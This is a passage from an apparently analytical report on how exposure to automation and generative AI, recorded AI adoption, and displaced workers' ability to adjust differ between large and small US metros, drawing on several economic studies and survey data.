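| New York | 57.6% | 42.2% | -0.05 | High | 49 | About 7% |
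| Austin | 59.2% | 44.3% | -0.03 | - | 52 | High |
| Riverside, CA | 64.8% | 47.6% | -0.07 | - | - | Low |
| Las Vegas | 67.8% | 48.2% | -0.16 | 31% | - | - |
| Toledo, OH | 62.9% | 49.0% | 0.03 | Low | - | - |
| Huntsville, AL | 55.0% | - | 0.13 | - | 49 | - |
| Ithaca, NY | 55.6% | 44.4% | -0.19 | - | - | High |
| Williamsport, PA | 67.0% | 48.8% | -0.07 | - | 41 | - |
| Kokomo, IN | 66.9% | 54.7% | -0.07 | - | - | Low |
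| Elkhart, IN | 70.3% | 54.6% | 0.43 | - | - | - |

San Jose and Washington have the lowest automation figures in the table and some of the highest scores for generative AI, while the small metros of Kokomo and Williamsport show the opposite pattern. Size does not fully explain the difference. Las Vegas and Riverside are large but resemble Kokomo and Williamsport, and the much smaller Huntsville and Ithaca resemble San Jose and Washington.

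The AI scores also rank some metros differently. New York and Austin are slightly below average in Webb's score but among the more exposed metros in the later ones. The difference is even larger for Ithaca, which is near the bottom of Webb's ranking but in the top 25 for projected job loss. Ithaca is a university town, and education accounts for much of the difference. Education jobs score -0.37 in Webb's measure, whereas Digital Planet expects the education sector to lose 8% of its jobs, more than the national average. Conclusions about which metros AI will affect most therefore depend on the kind of AI a score describes.

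### Which occupations reverse the ranking

The reversal comes from occupations whose share of jobs changes with city size and whose automation and AI scores differ sharply. Software development is the clearest case. Application developers' share of jobs roughly doubles in a city ten times larger, according to exponents estimated by Frank and colleagues. Their low automation scores reduced large metros' automation figures, but Digital Planet scores software developers 89.5 out of 100 for AI exposure, so they raise the same metros' AI figures.

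Other office professions follow a similar pattern. The share of market research analysts rises by about 73% with each tenfold increase in city size, and the share of computer programmers by about 47%. Cities with a higher share of either occupation had lower expected job impact in 2014. Both occupations score far above average on Webb's measure, and programmers are also near the top of Digital Planet's list.

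The reverse happens with food service and production. McKinsey considered most tasks in restaurants and factories automatable, but generative AI can do little of that work. Fast food and counter workers score 14 out of 100 in Digital Planet's exposure measure, and welders just under 14. Brookings considers generative AI unable to do the manual work of manufacturing, although the patents Webb studied covered much of it.

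Clerical work helps explain why neither gap is large. It is exposed to both older software and generative AI, and it is common in cities of every size, so it raises both kinds of score by similar amounts in large and small metros. McKinsey considered most of a payroll clerk's tasks automatable, and Brookings lists clerical work among the jobs most at risk from generative AI. In Frank and colleagues' data, general office clerks' share of jobs is only about 14% lower in a city ten times larger, and bookkeepers' share is about 9% lower.

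Some low-paid work, such as home health care, scores low on exposure to both automation and AI. Home health care keeps down the automation figure for McAllen, which also has the lowest AI score of the 100 largest metros. A metro can therefore have low exposure to both without being prosperous.

### Ratings older than AI agents

The 2023 ratings are based on a language model that answers one request at a time, with some allowance for software built around it. AI agents can now take a goal, choose their own tools, carry out many steps and check the result. A score that treats each task separately may not capture their ability to coordinate tasks, which used to be part of the worker's job.

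Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, tried to measure exposure to agents in five metros. For each task in an occupation, they multiply four numbers:

score = Σ over tasks of (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

Workflow coverage is the degree to which an AI agent could complete a task without handing it back to a person. Gupta and Kumar lower it for tasks that involve negotiation, legal responsibility, physical presence or emergencies. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93% of the 236 occupations they studied pass their threshold for moderate risk by 2030.

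The study is weak evidence about cities, however, because it does not use each metro's mix of jobs. Only the adoption term differs between metros, and Gupta and Kumar chose its values from indicators such as patents and venture capital. Their adoption curves reach about 91% in the Bay Area by 2030, 81% in Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 69% in New York. These assumed values alone make every occupation score about a third higher in the Bay Area than in New York. Some of the capability scores also come from tests of GPT-4, so they lag behind the technology the study covers.

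Better ratings could widen or narrow the gap between large and small metros. Suppose professional jobs make up 15 percentage points more of employment in a large metro than in a small one. If agents raised the exposure of professional work by 20 points more than that of other work, the gap would grow by 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. But the older ratings already class nearly all tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as exposed, so those scores can't rise much. Scores for clerical, sales and administrative jobs, which are common in small metros, could rise more. AI that controls capable robots would raise the scores of production work, and the gap could shrink or reverse again.

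Scores based on recorded use of AI are easier to keep up to date. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) calculated county exposure from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They gave uses in which the model completes a task with little input twice as much weight as uses in which a person works alongside it. In the most exposed counties, 14% to 19% of workers are in occupations that AI could do and that people already use it mainly to automate. State estimates range from 10% or 11% in places such as Nevada and Mississippi to 17% in the most exposed states.

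Their study is mainly about voting. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and these contain three-quarters of the 100 counties' population. Muro and his co-authors attribute the pattern to where people with different occupations live, and they do not claim that AI changes how people vote. Education alone could explain much of the correlation, since people with more education are more likely both to do office work and to vote Democratic.

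### Is there a size gradient for AI?

Frank and colleagues calculated how much automation exposure changes with each tenfold increase in a metro's size, but none of these studies does the same for AI exposure. The November 2019 study sorts places into rural areas and small, medium and large metros, and the 2025 analysis compares urban and rural counties. A gap between metropolitan and rural areas could exist even if size made no difference among metros.

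As a rough check, Indeed scores Williamsport, with about 115,000 people, at 41 and New York, with about 20 million, at 49. That difference of 8 points spans slightly more than two tenfold increases in population, so the score rises by about 3.6 points per tenfold increase. The true gradient is probably less steep, because Williamsport is one of the five lowest-scoring metros and most metros of its size must score higher.

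The relationship between metro size and exposure to AI may also not be a straight line. San Jose has about a tenth as many people as New York but scores 10 points higher, and Seattle, Washington, San Francisco and Austin also score higher than New York. The ten most populous metros are only average in Webb's measure as well. Exposure may rise with size among small and medium metros and then level off, with the highest scores in mid-sized and large metros that specialize in technology. Researchers could test this by fitting a curve to the scores of all 386 metros and checking whether size still has an effect after accounting for education and the share of technology jobs.

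## Recorded AI adoption and local employment

Large metros tend to score higher than small places on exposure to AI, and people in metropolitan counties use AI about twice as much as people in rural ones. Among the largest metros, however, exposure does not predict use well. New York scores high on exposure to generative AI, but its businesses report using AI less than the national average. Two studies found that employment did worse in areas with more AI adoption, but their data end in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

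### How many people use AI

Microsoft has the most detailed local figures. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in each US county. They started with Microsoft's records of which computer users opened ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar services. They then adjusted for local access to computers, phones and the internet, and scaled the results to match a national estimate of about 31%.

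The share is 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural counties. Use is therefore about twice as high in metropolitan counties as in rural ones, a much wider gap than the one in exposure. In the Brookings figures, generative AI could affect 35% of tasks in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones, a ratio of less than 1.2 to 1. The two studies classify counties differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

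One reason is that exposure describes jobs, while Microsoft's figures include students and people using AI at home. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of residents aged 18 to 24. In the college town of Williamsburg, Virginia, nearly three-quarters of residents use AI, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Trust may also matter: Axios reports that more than half of urban respondents think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural respondents.

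Among the 35 most populous metros, AI use ranges from almost 40% in Washington to just over 25% in Pittsburgh. Misra and colleagues conclude that population does not explain the ranking. Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta are near the top, while many of the lower-ranked metros are older industrial centers. Across counties, AI use is higher where more people work in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower where more work in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. This pattern holds among counties whose residents have similar ages and incomes and that are similarly urbanized. It mostly matches exposure scores for generative AI.

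The estimates are less reliable for small places. Where Microsoft has few users, the model relies on neighboring counties, residents' ages and whether the county is urban or rural. A rural county with unusually heavy AI use could get a low estimate because it is rural. As a check, Misra and colleagues left out one state at a time and predicted its larger counties from the rest of the country. These predictions differed from the full estimates by 2 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the urban-rural gap. But both sets of estimates come from Microsoft's records, so the check does not test whether Microsoft's users are typical. People who use only Apple computers or phones may use AI differently.

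### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks employers directly about their use of AI. It has six panels of about 200,000 businesses, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau publishes results by industry, by state and for the 25 most populous metros, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The published figures therefore don't allow a comparison of large and small metros.

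Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, analyzed the answers from September 2023 to April 2025. By the end of that period, between 78% and 86% of firms in the large metros said they did not use AI. About 7% of firms nationally didn't know whether they had used it, so not all of the remaining firms were users. San Francisco, Seattle and Miami had the highest use, while use grew more slowly in New York, Chicago and Atlanta.

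Later figures are higher partly because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would more clearly count. Under the old wording, about 10% of firms reported using AI in late 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Under the new wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

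In *The New AI Divide*, the office-space company WeWork compared the survey results that the Census Bureau released in January and July 2026, both of which use the new wording.

| Area | Firms using AI, January 2026 | Firms using AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| Detroit | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| Phoenix | 30.1% | 21.5% |
| Los Angeles | - | 19.7% |
| New York | - | 17.9% |
| United States | 17.7% | 21.7% |

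In July, 15 of the 25 metros were above the national rate, but the two largest, New York and Los Angeles, were below it. Both were among the ten metros with the highest scores for generative AI exposure in Indeed's data.

Much of the change in the table may be sampling error. Malik puts the response rate at about 16%, or 32,000 answers from each panel. A metro with 1% of the country's firms would supply about 320 of these, giving a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points for one release and 7 points for the change between two. The pattern of changes also looks random. Phoenix had the highest rate in January and fell the most, while Detroit had the lowest and rose the second most. Random errors produce such reversals because the highest and lowest results in a release tend to have the largest errors. New York's figure is more reliable because the metro has many more firms.

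These rates also count a small shop and a large hospital company equally. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Suppose a metro has 95 firms with 4 workers each and 5 firms with 400 each. If 20% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones use AI, the metro's rate is 21%, but the firms that use AI employ 37% of its workers. A metro with many tiny firms can therefore rank low even if most of its workers are at companies that use AI. The weighted figure doesn't measure how many workers use AI themselves.

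AI use seems to depend more on industry than on location. In July 2026, 43.7% of information firms and 37.6% of professional and technical firms used AI. Both rates exceeded the national rate by more than any large metro's did. Among firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 61.6% said it did not apply to their business. This is consistent with the idea behind exposure scores that AI use depends on the work people do, although some of these firms may not know what AI can do.

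### What AI companies report by state

Anthropic has published usage by state. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divided each area's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

An index of 1 means that an area uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. The District of Columbia had the highest index in the US, at 3.82, and Utah's was 3.78, also higher than California's. Utah also ranks near the top in Microsoft's estimates, along with Maryland, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey, so its high position does not depend on one product's popularity.

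The District's figure is harder to interpret because it covers only the center of the Washington metro. If people who live in Maryland or Virginia use Claude at an office in the District, their conversations may count toward the District's usage even though the people themselves count toward another state's population. This would raise the District's index even if the metro as a whole used Claude much less intensively. The index also measures conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can raise it.

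Appel and colleagues also found that local industries affect what people use Claude for. Information technology tasks were unusually common in California, financial services tasks in Florida, and document editing and career help in the District of Columbia.

The state figures cover conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's website for individual users, but not the service through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. The missing records are the ones most likely to involve replacing labor, because 77% of business use through that service followed a pattern of automation, in which Claude does most of a task, compared with about half of use on the website. OpenAI also publishes regional figures for ChatGPT, but describes them as covering countries and, where privacy rules allow, larger areas such as US states. State averages don't show the differences between a state's metros.

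### AI-related jobs and local employment, 2000 to 2020

Researchers need adoption figures that go back many years to study the effect on employment. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, covered 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2020. Since no survey had recorded local AI use over that period, they used growth in AI-related jobs as a substitute:

AI adoption = (AI-related jobs at the end of a decade - AI-related jobs at the start) / all jobs in 2000

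According to a 2024 manuscript of the study, Bonfiglioli and colleagues chose the jobs by listing 54 software products used for machine learning and data analysis, then looking for occupations whose job ads often require this software. They kept 19 occupations in computing, mathematics and related fields, including data scientists and statisticians but also web developers and computer support specialists.

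A booming city may hire more programmers and more workers in other jobs, which could make AI appear to raise employment. The study therefore used a shift-share design similar to the one in the robot research. It predicted each zone's AI adoption from the zone's industry mix in 1980 and the national growth of AI-related jobs in 188 industries.

With this correction, each additional AI-related job per 100 initial jobs lowered the change in the employment-to-population ratio over a decade by 1.59 percentage points. The average zone added 0.4 AI-related jobs per 100, which implies an effect of about 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A zone with 200,000 people and 100,000 jobs would therefore gain 400 AI-related jobs but have about 1,300 fewer jobs overall than a similar zone with no AI adoption.

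*AI adoption and jobs*, a summary from *Economic Policy*, the journal that published the study, calls this a fall in the employment rate relative to a world without AI. In the study's data, the ratio rose in the average zone, and the estimate implies that it would have risen 0.6 points more without AI. But Bonfiglioli and colleagues caution that the figure is not a true estimate of what would have happened without AI.

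The estimated losses were largest among less educated and production workers. Employment rose in the top tenth of the wage distribution and in science and engineering occupations. Most of the people who lost jobs were therefore not the professionals who score high on exposure to AI. The industries that adopted AI were mainly services, but employment fell in both services and manufacturing.

The zones with the highest predicted adoption include Boston, New York, Miami, Philadelphia, Washington and Chicago, as well as parts of California, Washington state, Texas and Arizona. Most of the Midwest, where robots had the largest effects, ranks low. If the estimates are right, AI slowed employment growth most in zones that include many of the country's largest cities, though other advantages could have outweighed the effect there.

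The main weakness is the measure of AI. A developer who writes ordinary payroll software counts as an AI-related worker, so the study may partly measure the growth of computing in general. Bonfiglioli and colleagues got similar results when they counted only data scientists and when they controlled for other information technology. AI-related jobs may also be concentrated where companies build AI rather than where others use it. The San Francisco Bay Area has 13% of the country's AI-related job postings, according to Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). When Bonfiglioli and colleagues left out the industries where these jobs grew fastest, including software and computer services, the estimated loss was slightly larger.

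The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate is 1.59 points with the shift-share correction and only 0.24 without it. Local booms could explain that difference, as Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue, but with so large a correction, the result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else held back employment in places with the same industries. In their checks for other economic shocks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 3.0 points.

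### AI-using firms and local employment, 2010 to 2021

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI use by the share of firms that had adopted it, rather than by AI-related jobs. A federal survey asked firms in 2021 about machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-driving vehicles for warehouses and factories. Huang averaged the adoption rates for these five technologies in each industry, then weighted the averages by each industry's share of jobs in a commuting zone. Huang also used European adoption rates and each zone's mix of industries in 1990 to filter out causes specific to the US.

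The employment-to-population ratio fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of this adoption measure than in one at the 25th, and average wages fell by about 3% more. For a difference of one standard deviation, the employment loss is 0.98 points, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.8. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found a loss of about 1 point for one standard deviation of their own measure. This agreement adds only limited support, because both studies compare the same zones over overlapping years with similar methods.

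Huang found no clear relationship between later AI adoption and changes in employment from 1980 to 2010, which makes long-running local decline a less likely explanation for the employment losses. The loss remained in most versions of the analysis, but it was not statistically clear in one that used industries in 1995 and left out the most exposed zones. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing and low-skill services, and among middle-skill workers and men.

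The effect is surprisingly large for such small differences in adoption. Huang's estimates imply that one more AI-using firm per thousand lowers a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.75 points relative to other zones. In a zone with 1,000 firms and 30,000 working-age people, that is 225 jobs. Adopters are often large, and averaging five technologies could make several adopters look like one, so the effect of each firm may be smaller. Even so, the measure could reflect other changes in the industries that adopted AI.

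The local adoption figures are also estimated from industry data, not recorded from firms in each zone. San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Washington score high, as expected, but so does Pittsburgh, which has the lowest use of the 35 metros in Microsoft's 2026 data. Pittsburgh's two scores don't directly contradict each other, because the sources measure different technologies in different years, but the scores show how far an estimate based on industry can be from actual use.

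### Why local and national effects can have opposite signs

As with robots, a comparison of commuting zones misses any benefit that all zones share, such as lower prices. To estimate the national effect, Huang built a model in which firms pay an upfront cost to adopt AI and then produce more cheaply. In the model, for each additional AI-using firm per thousand, the national employment-to-population ratio changes by between -0.20 and 0.15 percentage points and wages change by between -0.8% and 1.0%, depending on how much money AI saves. As in the robot model, the effect is negative when savings are small, and it becomes positive as savings approach 30%.

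A simplified example with two zones of equal size shows how a local loss can occur alongside a national gain. One zone has no new AI-using firms and the other has two per thousand, so the average is one. Each new adopter per thousand lowers local employment by 0.75 points, while both zones receive the same shared benefit. With savings of 27%, Huang's national estimate is 0.14 points, which implies a shared benefit of 0.14 + 0.75 = 0.89 points. At the low end of the range, the shared benefit is 0.55 points.

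| Change in employment-to-population ratio | Zone with no new adopters | Zone with two per thousand | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves a lot | +0.89 points | -0.61 points | +0.14 points |
| AI saves little | +0.55 points | -0.95 points | -0.20 points |

The gap between the zones is 1.5 points in both cases, so a researcher who compared only the zones would get the same answer whether AI had raised or lowered national employment. The national estimate therefore depends on assumptions about savings that researchers cannot test with the local data.

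Bonfiglioli and colleagues' figure of 0.6 points also leaves out any shared benefit, so it is not an estimate of AI's national effect. If large cities adopt AI first, they may bear more of the displacement while smaller places also benefit from the lower prices. Smaller places could still lose if their own firms compete with AI users elsewhere.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The data in these studies end before ChatGPT came out, so they are of limited help in judging generative AI. Language models can write, program and answer customers' questions, so they could affect different workers and cities than earlier AI did. Both studies break down their main results by type of worker or industry rather than by city size, so they don't establish whether the same amount of AI does more harm in small cities.

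Comparing metros since 2022 would require separating the effects of AI from those of the slump in technology hiring, which could also explain why Indeed Hiring Lab found somewhat fewer job postings in highly exposed metros. A useful study would compare metros with similar shares of technology jobs but different rates of AI use, especially if it included enough small metros to estimate the effect for them separately. Microsoft publishes estimates of AI use in individual metros that could help, although they combine use at work with use at home and school.

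In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms that used AI said it had not affected their total employment, WeWork reports, while 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. However, firms may not count jobs they would have filled without AI. The percentages also don't measure how many jobs changed, since a company that cut 1,000 jobs could be given the same weight as a shop that hired one person.

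## How easily displaced workers could adjust in large and small metros

After losing a job, a software developer with savings can spend months looking for the right position, while a 60-year-old office clerk in a small town may have to take the first one available. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimated workers' adaptive capacity, or how well they could find comparable work after losing a job. The estimates cover 356 occupations and 95.9% of US workers. When they combined adaptive capacity with exposure to AI, San Jose and Seattle had some of the lowest shares of vulnerable workers, and several college towns and state capitals had the highest.

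### Savings, age, skills and density

The index has four equally weighted parts. The savings part is the median wealth of an occupation's workers, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. People with savings can search longer for a job, although studies have found little evidence that they end up with better pay. The age part is the share of workers 55 or older, and a higher share lowers the score.

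Skills count as transferable if they resemble the skills that other occupations require, especially large and growing ones:

transferability = Σ over other occupations of (workers × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) / Σ (workers × (1 + projected growth))

Suppose there are two other occupations with 1,000 workers each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is expected to shrink by 20%, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and is expected to grow by 20%. Transferability is (0.9 × 800 + 0.5 × 1,200) / 2,000 = 0.66, compared with 0.70 if neither were expected to change size.

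Density describes the places where an occupation's workers are:

density = Σ over areas of (share of the occupation's workers in the area) × log(all workers per square mile in the area)

Manning and Aguirre convert each of the four parts to standard deviations from the average, reverse the sign for age, and take the mean. An occupation that scores -0.8 for savings, -0.9 for age, -0.2 for skills and -0.1 for density has a mean of -0.5. They then rank the occupations by this mean, so a final score of 0.75 indicates that workers in an occupation have more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers.

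Weighting the index's four parts equally is simple, but nothing suggests that they matter equally. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, recommended basing the weights on evidence about how much each characteristic helps people who lose their jobs. He also suggested a version that counts housing, the main form of saving for many households. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index with public data on density and got similar results. This checks the calculation, but not whether people in high-scoring occupations find work faster.

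### Ten mostly clerical occupations

Manning and Aguirre measure exposure to AI using the 2023 ratings of how many tasks a language model could speed up. Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50, mainly because workers in exposed occupations have more savings and live in denser places. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity.

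Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If the two scores were unrelated, this group would include about 9.3 million workers. Manning and Aguirre call these occupations vulnerable, meaning that losing the job would be hard on the worker, not that AI will eliminate it. About 86% of the workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, Brookings, 2026).

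| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million | Yes |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million | Yes |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 0.23 | 831,000 | Yes |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 0.24 | 469,000 | Yes |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 0.11 | 170,000 | Yes |
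| Receptionists | 58% | 0.30 | 965,000 | No |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 0.99 | 341,000 | No |
| Web developers | 64% | 0.97 | 79,000 | No |

Only ten occupations meet both conditions, and they account for all 6.1 million workers. The first three in the table make up more than 80% of that total, so it depends heavily on where the cutoff falls. Receptionists, for example, are almost as exposed as secretaries and only slightly better placed to adjust, but the total excludes them.

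This sensitivity may explain why a much lower number also circulates. The online abstract for Manning and Aguirre's book chapter gives 3.3 million vulnerable workers, or 2.5% of the workforce, based on 300 occupations. Their January 2026 working paper and the full text of the chapter, dated January 9, 2026, both give 6.1 million. Papanikolaou was already discussing a draft in September 2025, so the 3.3 million most likely comes from an earlier version and nobody updated the abstract, which makes 6.1 million the better figure to use.

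The later version covers 56 more occupations, but these employ only about 4% of the workforce, or 6 million people. Nearly half of those workers would have to be vulnerable to account for the whole increase. More likely, revised scores moved a large occupation across the cutoff. General office clerks alone would account for most of the difference, and their score of 0.22 is close to the cutoff of 0.25.

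### College towns and state capitals

Manning and Aguirre calculated the share of workers in vulnerable occupations in 927 areas. Most of these are micropolitan areas, which are smaller than metros. The share ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and the national average is 3.9%.

The highest shares are in college towns (such as Laramie, Wyoming; Stillwater, Oklahoma; and Huntsville, Texas), state capitals (such as Springfield, Illinois; Carson City, Nevada; and Frankfort, Kentucky), and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities, state agencies and regional service centers employ many clerks and secretaries, and one such employer can make up much of a small town's economy. The share is 2.9% in San Jose, 3.1% in Seattle and 3.4% in San Francisco.

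San Jose is near the top for exposure to generative AI and near the bottom for its share of vulnerable workers. But that share varies little between areas, and nine-tenths of them are between 3.1% and 5.2%. *Job Vulnerabilities to AI* (Meador, 2026) reports a share of 4.4% for Oklahoma, one of the ten states with the highest shares. Large metros have far more vulnerable workers because they have more jobs. A metro with 1 million jobs and a share of 3.1% would have 31,000 vulnerable workers, while a town with 20,000 jobs and the maximum share of 6.9% would have 1,380.

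Manning and Aguirre do not report a size gradient. The low shares they highlight are all in technology centers, which have unusually few clerical workers for their size. Small places would probably have most of the extreme shares even if size made no difference to the average. Data from Frank and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gradient, since they show that general office clerks' share of jobs is about 14% lower in a city ten times larger. If all ten vulnerable occupations followed that pattern, a share of 4.5% in a metro of 100,000 people would correspond to 3.9% in a metro of 1 million and 3.3% in one of 10 million. That difference is meaningful but smaller than the one between an ordinary small town and Laramie.

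### The same score in every city

These results can't show that workers in large metros can adjust more easily. The index, like the exposure scores, gives each occupation one national score, so a secretary in Frankfort and a secretary in New York both get 0.14.

Including density in the index doesn't solve this. Suppose half of an occupation's workers are in an area with 1,000 workers per square mile and half are in an area with 10. Their average log density is the same as if they all worked in an area with 100. The index then overstates the options of workers in the sparse area and understates those of workers in the dense one.

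Density affects the map indirectly. Occupations concentrated in large cities score higher on the index because of their location, so they are less likely to count as vulnerable, which lowers the vulnerable share of workers in those cities. Part of any size pattern therefore comes from how the index is constructed. That part is probably modest, since density is a quarter of the index and clerical jobs exist everywhere. Manning and Aguirre tried versions without density and still found the vulnerable workers mainly in clerical jobs, but they do not describe how the ranking of metros changed.

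The more serious omission, which Manning and colleagues acknowledge, is that two office clerks may have very different job alternatives depending on where they live. If a dense labor market helps people recover from a layoff, the true gap between large and small places is wider than the map shows. Studies that follow workers who lost their jobs can test whether it does help.

### After a plant or company closes

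Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Thick-market effects and churning in the labor market*, found that workers in densely populated areas change occupation and industry less often. They argue that a specialist who loses a job in a large market can usually find another employer who needs the same skills, while one in a small market may have to move to a field that doesn't use them.

People who leave jobs by choice could distort that comparison, so Bleakley and Lin also examined workers whose plant or company had closed or moved. In the 2007 version of the study, they estimate that these workers were about 7.6 percentage points less likely to change occupation for each tenfold increase in density (3.3 points for each one-unit increase in the natural log of density). In census data, however, workers with less than ten years of experience changed occupation more often in dense areas, perhaps because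 they were trying out careers while searching was easy. The study doesn't measure how long people were out of work or what they earned afterward.

Moretti and Yi (2024) measured both in *Size Matters*, using records of 423,000 workers who lost their jobs when their firms closed between 2011 and 2017. They define a labor market as one industry in one commuting zone, such as health care in Cleveland. The table compares similar workers from a market at the 90th percentile of size (about 13,000 jobs) and one at the 10th percentile (115 jobs).

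| Advantage of the larger market, one year after the closure | High school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a new job | +7.3 points | +10.7 points |
| Change in earnings | 7% better | 19% better |
| Chance of having moved to another commuting zone | -22 points | -25 points |

Able workers may prefer big cities, which would make big cities look better for job seekers than they are. Moretti and Yi avoid this problem by comparing people within the same commuting zone whose industries differ in size. They therefore do not estimate the effect of city size itself. Workers in a small city would count as being in a large market if their industry there is very large. This matters in college towns, where higher education may employ thousands of people, nearly all at one university. A secretary laid off by the university has few similar employers to turn to, even though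 the industry is large.

Clerical workers may also gain less from a large market than these averages suggest. Moretti and Yi found that market size mostly helps people with specialized skills. They contrast a computer scientist, who needs a particular kind of employer, with a janitor, who can do the same work almost anywhere. General office work is probably more like the janitor's. The exposed professionals in San Jose and Seattle, who already have the higher scores, are more likely to benefit.

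### When a whole occupation shrinks

When one employer closes, its workers can apply to others that are still hiring, but AI could reduce demand for the same occupation at every employer at once. A laid-off secretary in Chicago can apply to thousands of other offices, but that helps little if they are all cutting secretaries and other laid-off secretaries are competing for the remaining openings. Moretti and Yi describe the advantage of a large market as insurance against trouble at a single firm. They also cite a German study by Haller and Heuermann in which competition among job seekers outweighed the benefits of density. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their index is most informative when layoffs are isolated, because it is based mainly on research into local events.

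In that situation, workers need a different occupation that uses similar skills. Moro, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Universal resilience patterns in labor markets*, mapped these options in US cities. They scored the similarity of every pair of occupations from 0 to 1, using 232 skills and other job characteristics, and kept only the occupations that each city has. Adding up an occupation's similarities to all the others gives its number of links, and a city's job connectivity is a weighted average of those totals:

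job connectivity = Σ over occupations of (links²) / Σ over occupations of links

They then checked whether connectivity in 2007 predicted how high unemployment rose in the Great Recession. Unemployment peaked slightly lower in larger cities, but the number of jobs in a city accounted for only 3% of the variation. Connectivity alone accounted for 5%. A model with city size, the number of occupations and how evenly workers were spread across them accounted for 19%, and adding connectivity raised this to 23%. With those measures included, size no longer had a clear effect.

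The role of connectivity is hard to separate from that of the number of occupations, because a city with more occupations has more links. In the full model, the two have almost equal and opposite coefficients (-3.95 and 4.01), which often happens when two measures overlap heavily. The safest reading is that unemployment rose less in cities whose occupations were more alike than their number would suggest. A recession also differs from automation because, after a recession, employers eventually start hiring again in most of the occupations that lost workers.

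Moro and colleagues had to simulate the effects of automation. They removed every occupation to which Frey and Osborne gave a probability of automation above 0.4, made all its workers unemployed, and let them move into the remaining occupations according to how similar the occupations were. This is a crude test, since whole occupations rarely disappear and the probabilities are older than language models. Unemployment tended to rise more at first in small cities, as the earlier forecasts would imply, but only some of them recovered. Charlottesville, Virginia, had a bigger initial shock than Florence, Alabama, but recovered, while Florence got worse. Burlington, Vermont, and Bloomington, Indiana, are both small metros with a large university and had similar initial shocks, but only Burlington recovered, because its remaining occupations were still closely linked.

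## Exposure and city size in other countries

In most countries with data, cities have less automation risk and more exposure to generative AI than rural areas. This resembles the US pattern, but most foreign studies compare large regions, or cities with rural areas, rather than small cities with large ones. The British and Chinese studies that compare cities found a less clear pattern. Small British cities include both the least and the most exposed in the country. In China, exposure falls with size among the cities the government favors and rises with size among the rest, so there is no relationship overall.

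### Automation risk across regions

*Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2018*, from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimates the share of jobs at high risk of automation in regions that are mostly the size of a state or province. Regions with few jobs at risk had a large urban population, many university graduates and a strong service sector. The share ranged from about 4% around Oslo to nearly 40% in West Slovakia, according to the OECD's *Job automation risks vary widely across different regions within countries*. The OECD found that the share was higher where more people worked in industries that sell to other places, such as manufacturing.

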